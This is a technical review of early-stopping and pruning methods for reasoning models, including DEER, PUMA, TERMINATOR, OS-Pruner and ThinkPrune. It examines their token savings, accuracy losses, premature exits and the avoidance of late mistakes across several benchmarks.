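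The small saving on ZebraLogic is surprising because gpt-oss-20b's commitment boundary came, on average, no later than 68% of the way through the tokens on any benchmark. A detector that stopped most traces long after the boundary and a minority before it would produce both the low saving and the loss. This is consistent with the paper's diagnostics, in which the probe fired before the boundary in 6% of gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500 and in up to 20% on the benchmarks it hadn't been trained on.

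The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to 55% with "negligible impact on model performance". That description fits the loss at *k* = 5, where the saving was 26%, but not a loss of 9 points on MATH-500 or 11 on ZebraLogic. The 55% figure comes from a separate table on how well the probes located the boundary, which lists tokens saved but not accuracy. One of the entries at 55% is Gemma's on MATH-500, where the probe fired too early in 16% of traces and never fired in 25%. An appendix gives much better figures for the Gemma probe selected as best, with 5% early and none missed, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

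Scalena and colleagues are more careful in their discussion of limitations, where they acknowledge that the loss isn't zero and that even a small share of premature stops may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical work. They leave it to later research to choose thresholds for each task and acceptable level of risk.

### A control of equal length

When a pruning method preserves accuracy, any cut of the same size might have done as well. A length-matched control tests this by removing the same number of tokens regardless of their content.

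Yuan and colleagues ran such a control for a method that removes checks from anywhere in a trace. They split a trace into steps and had another language model graph which steps depend on which and label each one "progress" or "review". A program then deleted a review step if fewer than two later steps depended on it, directly or indirectly, or if it lay in the last tenth of the graph's depth. The second condition is a rule about position, although it applies only to review steps. Neither condition tests whether deleting a step changes the answer.

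Pruning shortened the average trace in their dataset by 31%, from 6,468 tokens to 4,439. For the comparison, they sampled 1,000 problems from the training data and gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation the full trace, the pruned trace or a control as long as the pruned one. The model produced eight answers in each case.

| Trace supplied | Accuracy | Consistency of the eight answers |
|---|---|---|
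| Full | 98.95% | 99.60% |
| Pruned with the graph | 93.70% | 90.69% |
| Cut to the same length | 73.60% | 69.10% |

Consistency here is the sum of the squared shares of the different answers, so it is 100% when all eight answers agree and 62.5% when they split six to two. Accuracy and consistency both depended heavily on which steps were pruned. Pruning with the graph still lowered accuracy by about 5 points. It also lowered consistency, so the model's answers to the same question varied more than before.

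The control is hard to use for a decision about cutting endings because it is unclear which part of each trace was removed. Yuan and colleagues write that they truncated the traces "from the beginning". Taken literally, this means they removed the start and kept the end, the reverse of the cut considered here. It might also mean that they counted tokens from the beginning and dropped whatever came after the limit.

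The numbers fit the second reading somewhat better. A trace that has lost its start usually still states the answer near its end, and a model that could copy that answer should score well above 74%. But Han and colleagues' results for the same model suggest that losing the last 31% can do substantial damage, and the traces here were much longer than theirs. This is still a guess about an ambiguous phrase. The experiment shows that two cuts of equal size can have very different effects, but it doesn't establish how harmful it is to remove the last third of a trace.

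### Training under a token limit

All the cuts so far interrupt a model that would have gone on writing. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, train the model to work within the limit instead. They use reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on a maximum length *L*. For a question *q* and an output *Y*, the reward is

$$R(Y,q;L)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the first } L \text{ tokens of } Y \text{ contain a correct final answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

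A correct answer that arrives after the limit gets no reward. Starting with a tight limit would give the model few rewards to learn from, so the researchers also tried lowering *L* in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they kept the version with the shortest outputs among those whose accuracy on older competition problems had dropped by no more than a tenth.

One of the paper's examples shows what training changes. A woman walks four miles every third day, and the model must find the fewest miles she can walk in February. The right answer is 36, because she can start on the third day of the month. With a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens, the untrained model used 453 to understand the question, 354 to reach an answer of 40 and 991 to check it. It was about 200 tokens into a second attempt when it hit the limit and had to answer, and it gave 40. After training,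 the model used 166 tokens to understand the question, found both 40 and 36, and finished in about 1,400 tokens.

The cap came too early in this case, but a causal rule might not have done better. The untrained model kept returning to 40 during almost a thousand tokens of checking, so a detector that stops at a stable answer could easily have stopped it there.

Hou and colleagues averaged their results over four mathematics benchmarks. These are the figures after all three stages:

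| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation, 1.5 billion parameters | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The first model lost no accuracy on average, but it had not been through reinforcement learning before, so the extra training may have raised its accuracy and hidden a loss from the shorter traces. DeepScaleR, the same model after earlier reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points. QwQ-32B lost 3.2 points overall and 6.3 on the hardest benchmark, AIME 2024, where its score fell from 78.8% to 72.5%. The paper's introduction gives the loss for these two models as 2%, which is too low for both.

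The token limit applies only during training, so a developer who needs a firm maximum in use would still have to add a cap. After training with a maximum of 2,000 tokens, the small distilled model averaged 1,938 tokens on MATH-500 but 5,631 on AIME 2024, where QwQ-32B averaged 7,631. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can still reason at length when a problem requires it.

Training also removes different text than truncation does. Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the reasoning steps and found that, after training, a smaller share went to rechecking, exploring alternatives and presenting the answer, and a larger share to calculation and using known theorems, so the shortening happened throughout the trace. Under budget forcing on MATH-500, the trained distilled model reached about the same accuracy as the original with roughly half the thinking tokens. A tight limit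 hurts an ordinary model partly because it interrupts reasoning that the model wasn't trained to fit within the limit.

### Where a length limit is the better tool

Checking a token count takes almost no compute, and a cap works the same way on every model, including those whose activations and reasoning are hidden. Building the probe took much more compute, because Scalena and colleagues sampled 8 or 16 traces for each question and needed forced answers at every sentence of the traces they analyzed. They also trained a separate probe for each model on its internal activations, so the method can't be used on closed models.

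A cap also sets a predictable maximum cost. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of $50 per million output tokens, a 25,000-token limit keeps the output charge for a request to at most $1.25. A causal rule doesn't guarantee a maximum, because some traces never settle. If Scalena and colleagues' probe never fires, the model writes its full trace, and a model stuck in a loop could continue until something else stops it.

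It is easy to choose a cap by testing several on a sample of problems and measuring the accuracy lost at each, but the result holds only for similar problems. If users start to ask harder questions, the same cap will cut off more traces before they settle. A detector that responds to each trace can partly adjust to this change, but only if it still works on the new problems, and the ZebraLogic result puts that in doubt.

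The two kinds of rule can also work together, with a detector to end most chains and a cap for those it misses. In the ten-chain example, adding a cap at 900 tokens to the detector that fires 100 tokens late raises the saving from 35.5% to 37%, but it cuts off the chain that would have settled at 950. A cap that low saves little more because the detector has already ended most of the chains. A cap is more useful well above the usual settling points, where it affects only chains that would otherwise continue for thousands of tokens.

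## How can a system decide to stop while the model is still reasoning?

An early-exit method has to judge from the prefix alone whether the model should keep going. The methods that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed all follow the same procedure and differ mainly in the evidence they use:

1. The model writes the next token, and the system adds it to the prefix.
2. A checkpoint rule decides whether this is a place to consider stopping, such as the end of a paragraph. If it isn't, the model goes on writing.
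3. At a checkpoint, the system computes a signal. This might be the model's confidence in a trial answer, a provisional answer drawn from the prefix.
4. A stopping rule turns the signal into a decision, often by comparing it with a threshold.
5. If the decision is to stop, the system inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its final answer. Otherwise the system discards any trial answer and the reasoning continues where it left off.

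A token cap ends any trace that never satisfies the stopping rule.

### Agreement between trial answers

A model that keeps giving the same answer may have settled on it. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* describes Answer Convergence, a method that Liu and Wang published in 2025, as stopping when consecutive trial answers agree. In the earlier lamp example, the trial answers were 60 before any reasoning, 64 after step 1, and 72 after each later step. The model could give the final answer after step 2, but a system that requires two matching answers has to wait for the second 72. It therefore stops after step 3 and cuts only the closing restatement.

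Agreement shows only that the answer has stayed the same for a short stretch. Scalena and colleagues found that models often hold a confident answer for a while and then change it, so a rule that needs just two matching answers can easily stop before the change.

Answer Convergence also has a learned version. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) tested one in which a classifier predicts whether the current answer will stay the same until the end of the trace. The classifier learns from finished traces, where the developer can see whether the answer later changed, and it needs no trial answers once in use.

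### Confidence in a trial answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, check how sure the model is of a single trial answer. Their method, DEER, uses words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as checkpoints, because these often open a new line of thought. When one appears, the system replaces it with a prompt for the answer. If the trial answer has *n* tokens and $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token *v* at position *i*, the confidence is

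$$C=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v}\,p_i(v)\Big)^{1/n}$$

*C* is the geometric mean of the highest probability at each position. If *C* is above 0.95, the reasoning stops. Otherwise, the system restores the original word and the model carries on. Suppose a model writes 72 as two digits with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.91. Then *C* is about 0.949, just too low to stop. The lamp trace contains no word like "Wait", so DEER would never check it.

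Yang and colleagues report that, on five benchmarks, DEER shortened the output of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek by 38.5% and raised the model's accuracy from 64.2% to 69.2%. Some of the accuracy gain may reflect a weak baseline. With its full reasoning traces, the model scored only 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond, about what guessing among four options would give, while *Stop When Reasoning Converges* lists 49.0% for the same model and benchmark.

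### The entropy of one token

A trial answer may not be necessary. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, add the end-of-thinking marker to the prefix after each paragraph and look at the probabilities of the very next token, without generating anything further. They compute the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 if the model is evenly split between two first tokens and 0.13 if the split is 97% to 3%.

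The stopping rule depends on how much *H* is still moving. After each paragraph, the system updates a running mean *M* and a running variance *V*, in which recent values count most:

$$M\leftarrow(1-\alpha)M+\alpha H,\qquad V\leftarrow(1-\alpha)V+\alpha(H-M)^2$$

With $\alpha$ at about 0.2, the average reaches back roughly five paragraphs. The system stops the reasoning when *V*, corrected for its starting value of 0, falls below a threshold.

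This rule detects when the uncertainty has stopped changing, even if it is still high. If *H* stayed at 0.69 from the first paragraph on, then after 27 paragraphs *V* would fall below 0.001, a threshold Wang and colleagues used in one experiment, and the system would stop the model while it was still evenly split. In practice, they found that on questions the model couldn't solve, the entropy kept fluctuating and the model often used its whole budget. For GPQA-Diamond, they therefore reported savings only on questions the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time, which leaves out the questions where the rule saves least.

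On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the rule matched the accuracy of a fixed token limit while using 12% to 22% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, it performed about as well as a confidence score based on five answer tokens, with a fifth of the computation.

A second model can also compute the entropy. Wang and colleagues fed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a 4-billion-parameter model running locally and used that model's entropy to decide when Claude should stop. This method doesn't need access to the closed model's probabilities, but it does need the full text of the reasoning, which Anthropic no longer returns.

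### Repetition, then verification

A model can have a steady, confident answer while it is still exploring. PUMA, the method in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, therefore waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself before prompting the model for an answer.

PUMA uses a small embedding model to turn each reasoning step into a list of numbers. The model was trained to give two steps similar numbers when the second only restates or rechecks the first, and different numbers when it makes progress. A general-purpose embedding model would not be enough, because two consecutive steps may share a topic and most of their words even when the second advances the solution. PUMA flags a step when its cosine similarity to the previous step is above 0.35.

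A flag only starts the second stage. At the first flagged step, the system draws a trial answer $A_1$ and computes its confidence $C_1$ in much the same way as DEER. At the next flagged step it draws $A_2$ and $C_2$. With the default settings, it stops if all three of these conditions hold:

$$C_1>0.98,\qquad A_2=A_1,\qquad C_2\ge C_1-0.03$$

Suppose the first two flagged steps both give the answer 72. If the confidence is 0.99 at the first and 0.97 at the second, PUMA stops. If the second confidence is 0.95, PUMA continues because confidence has dropped too far. As a fallback for loops, PUMA can stop at a confidence of 0.8 when a trace has passed 50 steps and keeps producing flagged steps.

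PUMA would save no tokens on the lamp trace. Steps 3 and 4 are the most likely to be flagged, and the trace is over by step 4. The method is meant for long traces with many rounds of checking. Across five models and five benchmarks, it reduced tokens by 26.2% on average with no overall loss of accuracy.

### Learning where the answer first appears

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe to recognize when the trace has just reached its final answer. It defines the best stopping point as the earliest position in a finished trace where the reasoning arrives at the answer the model eventually gives, right or wrong. In the lamp trace, this is the end of step 2. A stronger model might already give 72 when forced to answer after step 1, so the paper's "optimal" length isn't always the shortest one that gives the same answer.

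Finding these positions in thousands of training traces is difficult because text matching often picks up the wrong occurrence of a number or misses an equivalent expression. Nagle and colleagues have another reasoning model take the answer from the finished output, find the passage where the trace first derives it, and check that the passage contains the answer. If the check fails, the model tries again.

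The probe is a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small classifier on top. After every token, it predicts whether the answer has appeared. The system stops when most of the last ten predictions are positive, so a single false positive can't end the reasoning on its own. Across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, this shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average.

### Is another step worth its tokens?

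Ehab and colleagues argue that a system should compare stopping now with continuing, since confidence in the current answer covers only half of that decision. Their method, OS-Pruner, assigns a reward to stopping at any point:

$$r=A-\lambda L$$

*A* is 1 if the forced answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, *L* is the number of tokens written so far, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per token. At $\lambda=0.00001$, another 1,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point.

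The best policy stops when the chance of being right now, *A*(prefix), is at least as high as the expected value of going on:

$$A(\text{prefix})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(\text{longer prefix})-\lambda\times\text{new tokens}\big]$$

Here *V* is the value of the longer prefix if the system makes the best choice at every later step. The right-hand side varies by prefix, so no single confidence threshold can replace it.

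Suppose two traces each have a 10% chance of giving the right answer if stopped, and the penalty per token, $\lambda$, is 0.0001. The first will reach the right answer in another 500 tokens, for a value of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The second will write 5,000 more and still be wrong, for a value of −0.5. A confidence threshold must either stop both, for an average value of 0.10, or continue both, for 0.225. Continuing only the first gives 0.525. Ehab and colleagues prove that the loss from using a threshold can be arbitrarily large relative to the threshold's value. The proof assumes that the better policy can tell the two traces apart, which a real system has to learn to do from the model's activations.

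To train its stopping policy, OS-Pruner generates full traces and forces an answer after every paragraph, so the reward for each stopping point is known in advance. It then adjusts copies of the model's last two layers and adds a small output layer that gives the probability of stopping at each paragraph.

On problems the model never solves, *A* is always 0 and each further token lowers OS-Pruner's reward, so the ideal choice is to stop immediately. TERMINATOR would instead let the model continue until the wrong answer appears. The OS-Pruner reward therefore favors preserving accuracy but gives no benefit for preserving a wrong answer.

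OS-Pruner cut the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation's reasoning on MATH-500 from 3,377 to 1,325 tokens, and accuracy changed from 77.4% to 78.1%. A classifier with the same architecture, trained only to predict whether the current answer was correct, used 2,247 tokens and scored 76.9%. The advantage was less clear for gpt-oss-20b, where OS-Pruner used fewer tokens than the classifier (728 against 1,055) but was also less accurate (89.4% against 92.0%). On AIME problems, a third model that already wrote short traces lost 7.5 points of accuracy when OS-Pruner cut its reasoning by 54%. These figures are for the setting with the best combined score for accuracy and length, apparently chosen after testing, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

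### The answer nobody has seen

The six signals measure different things, and none of them is the answer that the unwritten tail would have produced.

| Method | What the system reads | What the signal estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Answer Convergence | Consecutive trial answers | Whether the answer has held steady recently |
| DEER | Token probabilities in a trial answer | How sure the model is of the answer it would give now |
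| EAT | Probabilities of the first token after the marker | Whether uncertainty about the answer has stopped changing |
| PUMA | Similarity between steps, then trial answers | Whether the reasoning is repeating itself and the answer is steady |
| TERMINATOR | Activations | Whether the trace has reached the answer it will end with |
| OS-Pruner | Activations | Whether further reasoning is worth its cost |

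The first four signals describe only the current prefix. TERMINATOR and OS-Pruner use what happened in other traces to make a prediction about the rest of this one.

A forced answer shows only what the model would answer now. To find out what it would answer later, the system has to let it write the rest of its reasoning, which uses the tokens that stopping would have saved. So a stopping rule relies on earlier traces, in which answers seldom changed after the signal was similar.

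A system can't use a signal to distinguish two traces if the signal is the same for both, even if the traces would continue differently. Suppose each gives a trial answer of 72 with a confidence of 0.97. In one, the model is about to restate the total. In the other, it is about to reread the question and find that it misread a number. Stopping the second trace is a premature exit if the correction would have been right.

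### What checking costs

Checks cost tokens whether or not they lead to a stop. If the system spends *c* tokens on a check after every *g* tokens of reasoning, and stops after a share *x* of the full trace, the total is *x*(1 + *c*/*g*) times the length of that trace. It saves tokens only if

$$x<\frac{1}{1+c/g}$$

If the system generates a 20-token trial answer every 100 tokens, it has to stop before 83% of the trace to save tokens. If it generates only one token every 100, as in the entropy method, it has to stop before 99%. In the coding tasks that Nguyen and colleagues used, a complete answer averaged around 600 tokens, so generating one every 100 tokens would require stopping before 14% of the trace.

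*Stop When Reasoning Converges* counts trial answers in its totals. These are its averages over five benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. Dynasor also looks for agreement between trial answers, checking at fixed token intervals.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 0% |
| No reasoning | 38.7% | 79.9% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1% | 81.9% |
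| Dynasor | 45.9% | 36.6% |
| DEER | 57.9% | 21.5% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |

Answer Convergence saved 81.9% of the tokens, but accuracy fell by almost 23 points, to less than the model scored with no reasoning at all. PUMA's 2.2-point accuracy gain comes entirely from two 30-problem AIME competitions, where it solved three extra problems in one and one extra in the other. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.0 points on OlympiadBench.

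DEER had the largest increase in token use in the comparison, using 313% more tokens than full reasoning on GPQA-Diamond with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. If the model keeps writing "Wait" and never becomes confident enough to stop, the system generates the full trace plus every trial answer. PUMA, which draws trial answers only after a flag, used 9.3% fewer tokens than full reasoning in the same test.

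PUMA's developers ran these baselines themselves, and their setup may not show the competing methods at their best. For the DeepSeek distillation on GPQA-Diamond, Yang and colleagues report that DEER used 47% fewer tokens, but in the PUMA comparison it used 17% more. Yang and colleagues measure the average length of the output, so they may have left out the discarded trial answers. Answer Convergence also did much better when another group tested it. When Ehab and colleagues ran its learned version on the same model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell only from 71.4% to 70.2%, with 13% fewer reasoning tokens. However, they had replaced the original classifier with a larger one, so the two groups tested substantially different versions of the method.

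Stopping early can save tokens and still make the reply slower. *When Is Thinking Enough?* compares DEER with its own method, DTSR, in which the model rates from 0 to 100 how sufficient its reasoning is. On MATH-500, DEER shortened the output from 4,480 to 2,601 tokens but raised the time per problem from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. On another set of competition problems, the time almost doubled, from 8.3 to 15.6 seconds. DTSR was faster than full reasoning on both. Here too, the baseline results come from a paper proposing a competing method. Yang and colleagues propose reducing the delay by generating the trial answer in parallel with the next stretch of reasoning, which saves time but no tokens.

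Methods that read activations don't generate trial answers, but they still take some computing. TERMINATOR's extra layer slowed generation by 10.8% on Qwen3-8B and 7.5% on Qwen3-14B. Because the traces were shorter, the average time for a MATH-500 problem on Qwen3-8B still fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. Setting up these methods takes more computing than this. Preparing OS-Pruner's training data for the DeepSeek distillation took about four days on four A100 graphics processors, and a developer would have to repeat this for every new model.

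### Ten methods on the same traces

Nguyen and colleagues ran ten methods on the same stored traces, which avoids some of the problems of other setups. They used five open-weight models and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and factual accuracy. The methods include DEER, PUMA, Answer Convergence and TERMINATOR, but not EAT or OS-Pruner.

When a stored trace reaches a checkpoint for any method, the system generates one trial answer. Every method due for a check then uses as much of that answer as it requires. On non-coding tasks, trial answers were limited to 20 tokens, which prevents the runaway token use that DEER had in the PUMA comparison.

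Each method was compared with an oracle. The model was forced to answer each question at a fixed set of token budgets, and the oracle took the smallest budget that gave a correct answer. No real system can do this, because it requires the answer key. On mathematics and science, the oracle scored 89.4% with gpt-oss-20b, while full reasoning scored 82.4%.

Part of this lead is probably luck. The oracle counts a question as solved if any budget gives a correct answer, and the model samples its answers with some randomness. If a model had a 30% chance of being right at each of five budgets, and the attempts were independent, the oracle would be right 83% of the time. The effect should be largest on questions with only two possible answers, such as those in the factuality benchmark HaluEval. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the lead depends on the budgets and the sampled answers.

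Their measure, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), combines accuracy and cost. Let *a* and *C* be a method's accuracy and average token count, $a_0$ the accuracy without reasoning, and $a_H$ and $C_H$ the oracle's accuracy and token count. Then

$$\mathrm{TITE}=G\times E,\qquad G\approx\frac{a-a_0}{a_H-a_0},\qquad E=\min\Big(1,\frac{C_H}{C}\Big)$$

*G* is the share of the possible accuracy gain that the method achieves, limited to the range 0 to 1. *E* compares the resources the method uses with those the oracle uses.

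On a coding benchmark with gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 38.5% without reasoning, 51.0% with full reasoning and 62.4% for the oracle. DEER scored 52.8%, 1.8 points above full reasoning, so *G* was about 0.60. Its TITE was 0.074, which puts *E* at about 0.12 and means DEER used roughly eight times as many tokens as the oracle. A variant of DTSR had a higher TITE, 0.141, even though it scored only 46.4%, 4.6 points below full reasoning. A reader who needs to keep the full model's accuracy can first rule out methods that fall below it, then use TITE to choose among the rest.

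### From one model or task to another

The table below shows accuracy on mathematics and science for four of the methods, with TITE in brackets.

| | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 29.7% |
| DEER | 57.3% (0.401) | 77.3% (0.381) | 68.6% (0.223) | 74.0% (0.193) | 71.5% (0.331) |
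| Answer Convergence | 57.7% (0.385) | 74.1% (0.289) | 65.6% (0.164) | 72.1% (0.163) | 70.5% (0.227) |
| PUMA | 56.4% (0.404) | 79.9% (0.278) | 65.1% (0.108) | 78.4% (0.165) | 72.0% (0.269) |
| TERMINATOR | 30.2% (0.090) | 45.0% (0.089) | 57.2% (0.079) | 63.3% (0.077) | 28.6% (0.012) |

All four methods lost accuracy on every model, including PUMA and DEER, whose developers had reported little or no loss on average. The loss varied widely by model. PUMA lost less than 4 points on four models but 15 on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 3.7 on the larger model from the same family. Qwen3.5-4B is also the model that kept reasoning after nearly half of the early forced stops. This could explain some of the loss if the extra reasoning ran into the 2,048-token limit on answers.

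TERMINATOR did far worse here than in the tests by Nagle and colleagues, where it gave one of the best combinations of accuracy and length in 14 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. On R1-Qwen3-8B, it scored slightly below the model with no reasoning. The method needs a new probe for each model, and Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs only on mathematics problems, while the original training data also included science and code. Nguyen and colleagues also seem to have labeled the training traces by testing where a forced answer worked instead of finding where the answer first appeared. The poor results may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of reproducing the method as to the method itself.

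Nagle and colleagues found that a probe transfers imperfectly between subjects. A probe trained only on code left 96% of the reasoning in place on GPQA-Diamond. This failure is fairly harmless because the model keeps its accuracy, though it saves almost no tokens.

Code was harder than mathematics for most methods in the audit. The best TITE on the coding benchmark was below 0.15 for every model except Gemma. Confidence is a poor guide for code because programs often open with import statements and a function declaration, which the model can predict before it has worked out the solution. Nguyen and colleagues allowed longer trial answers for code, and left Answer Convergence, Dynasor and PUMA out of the comparison because complete trial programs would have taken too much computation. DEER gained 1.8 points over full reasoning with gpt-oss-20b but lost 8.5 with Qwen3.5-9B.

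On the factuality benchmarks, stopping early was sometimes worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full reasoning, 52.4% with none, and 46.5% when DEER stopped it early, so the partial reasoning used tokens and made the answers worse. R1-Qwen3-8B, however, scored higher with DEER (56.5%) than with full reasoning (54.0%).

Nguyen and colleagues used the default settings for the methods that need no training. Raising DEER's threshold for Qwen3.5-4B might well reduce the loss of accuracy, but the traces would be longer, and a developer would need a set of problems with known answers to choose the threshold.

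## Does early stopping lose corrections or prevent mistakes?

Early stopping does both. If the removed text would have corrected a wrong answer, the cut loses that correction. If it would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the cut prevents the mistake. Let *L* be the share of all problems where the cut turns a right answer wrong, and *G* the share where it turns a wrong answer right. Then

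$$\text{accuracy after the cut}-\text{accuracy of the full traces}=G-L$$

Suppose a developer tests a stopping rule on 1,000 problems, of which the full traces solve 800. The rule loses 30 corrections and avoids 25 late mistakes. Accuracy falls only from 80.0% to 79.5%, but 55 answers have changed between right and wrong. Another rule might lose six corrections and avoid one mistake, which lowers accuracy by the same half point but changes only seven answers. The second rule is better for anyone who relies on individual answers.

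A net change this small is also hard to measure. If each of the 55 changes were equally likely to be in either direction, the gap between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 7.4 problems, so a gap of five could easily be due to chance. At the same rates, the developer would need about 8,800 problems for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

Zhou and colleagues found that some of the changes would also occur between two full runs. Comparing a cut with one stored trace overcounts the mistakes that cutting prevents, because another full run would have avoided some of them anyway.

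### Corrections lost

PUMA's developers measured lost corrections for the two signals that most early-exit methods use. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, they took finished traces from five models on five benchmarks, forced a trial answer after every step, and looked at the first point where each signal would have stopped the trace. The confidence signal required a trial answer with confidence above 0.95, and the agreement signal required three identical trial answers in a row.

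| | Confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First stop comes at a wrong answer | 44.4% | 64.1% |
| Share of those wrong stops where the full trace ends right | 42.4% | 54.8% |
| Share of all stops that lose a right answer | about 19% | about 35% |

The middle row gives the premature exits. The other wrong stops don't lower accuracy, because the full trace would have been wrong too. The last row is the product of the two rows above it, and is approximate because the study may have weighted the benchmarks differently in each.

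The first row gives every benchmark equal weight, so two AIME competitions with 30 problems each make up two-fifths of it. On MATH-500 alone, the confidence signal stopped at a wrong answer in 27.9% of cases and the agreement signal in 37.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the most accurate of the three models in the main results, had the largest share of premature exits among its wrong stops, at 57.4% for confidence and 66.0% for agreement. That makes sense, because a model that usually ends up right is more likely to correct an early wrong answer.

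These rates don't carry over to the published methods that use the signals. With the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on MATH-500, the confidence signal stopped at a wrong answer in 31.9% of cases. But DEER, which uses the same threshold, scored 90.6% in the same paper, compared with 90.0% for full traces. DEER checks only at words such as "Wait", so it has fewer chances to stop too soon. The model also writes a complete final answer after DEER stops it, and may finish the calculation in it.

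Each extra check is another chance to accept a wrong answer that happens to look settled, and an experiment with PUMA supports this. When its developers removed the repetition detector, PUMA tested a trial answer at every step, drawing 3.3 times as many as before. Accuracy on the same model, averaged over the five benchmarks, fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

PUMA's developers also varied the thresholds, using the same model on OlympiadBench and GPQA-Diamond. They tried confidence levels from 0.93 to 0.97 and runs of one to eight matching answers, and found no setting that was both safe and efficient. But the confidence range is narrow and leaves out 0.98, the level PUMA itself requires.

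The counterfactual test covers only stops at wrong answers. It doesn't count stops at a right answer when the full trace would have ended without it, so it measures *L* but not *G*.

Nagle and colleagues train a probe, TERMINATOR, to find where a trace first reaches its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. If it worked perfectly, it would neither lose corrections nor prevent mistakes. For example, if a trace reaches the correct answer, 72, but ends on 70, the probe's target is the place where 70 first appears, so the mistake would remain.

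An imperfect probe can still stop too early, and the risk should grow the later the answer arrives. Suppose a probe has a 1% chance of a false alarm in every 1,000 tokens before the answer. It would stop too early in 1% of traces if the answer arrives after 1,000 tokens, and in about 18% if it arrives after 20,000. Traces with late answers probably also come from harder problems, where later reasoning matters most.

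### Late mistakes avoided

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) give evidence that stopping early can prevent mistakes. They distinguish verbose overthinking, where a model reaches the right answer and keeps it through unnecessary text, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one. To tell them apart, they split each trace at its line breaks and forced the model to answer from every prefix, including the empty one.

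Most of the experiments concern models that reason about images. In one example, a model had to say what would happen in a food web if the gulls disappeared. It first answered correctly that krill would decrease, then changed its answer to herring, even though its own explanation said herring would increase. Another language model sorted 4,842 harmful cases by cause and attributed most of them to faulty logic or misread images. Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any benchmark.

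The study also includes two models working from text alone:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, first correct prefix | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The middle column is the score of an oracle that checks each prefix against the answer key and stops at the first correct one. Apart from rounding, it equals the sum of the other two columns, because a trace with at least one correct prefix must end either right or wrong. The oracle's gain is therefore just the harmful rate again, and adds no evidence. The oracle stops only when the answer is right, so it never loses a correction (*L* is zero), and its gain is an upper limit on *G*.

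Luck inflates that limit, as it probably did for Nguyen and colleagues' oracle. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 lines, which gave about 125 chances for a correct answer to appear among four options. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was less common on multiple-choice questions (11% of solved samples) than on free-form ones (24%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. This is good evidence that guessing isn't the main cause, although the free-form questions may have been harder.

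Lucky guesses are much less likely on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the AIME sample may be very small. The competition has 30 problems, yet the percentages are all multiples of one twelfth for Qwen3 and one eighteenth for InternS1, which suggests that the results come from about 12 and 18 traces, respectively.

Caldarella and colleagues also tested a rule that a real system could use. It stops when the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. These are averages for the image-reasoning models:

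| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Lines per trace | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Unchanged for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Unchanged for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

Stopping early lowered accuracy and raised the harmful rate. This can happen when the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one and the rule stops it before it would have switched back.

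The reported increase in the harmful rate is too large to come from early stopping alone. Without early stopping, 66.5% of traces ended right and another 10.1% had been right earlier but ended wrong, so 76.6% contained a correct prefix. Cutting the same traces shorter can't raise that share. With accuracy at 64.3%, the harmful rate could therefore be at most 12.3%, but the reported rate was 18.4%. For the two-step rule, the limit is 13.4%. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the researchers sampled new traces or new forced answers. The fall in accuracy still means that these rules lost more right answers than they gained.

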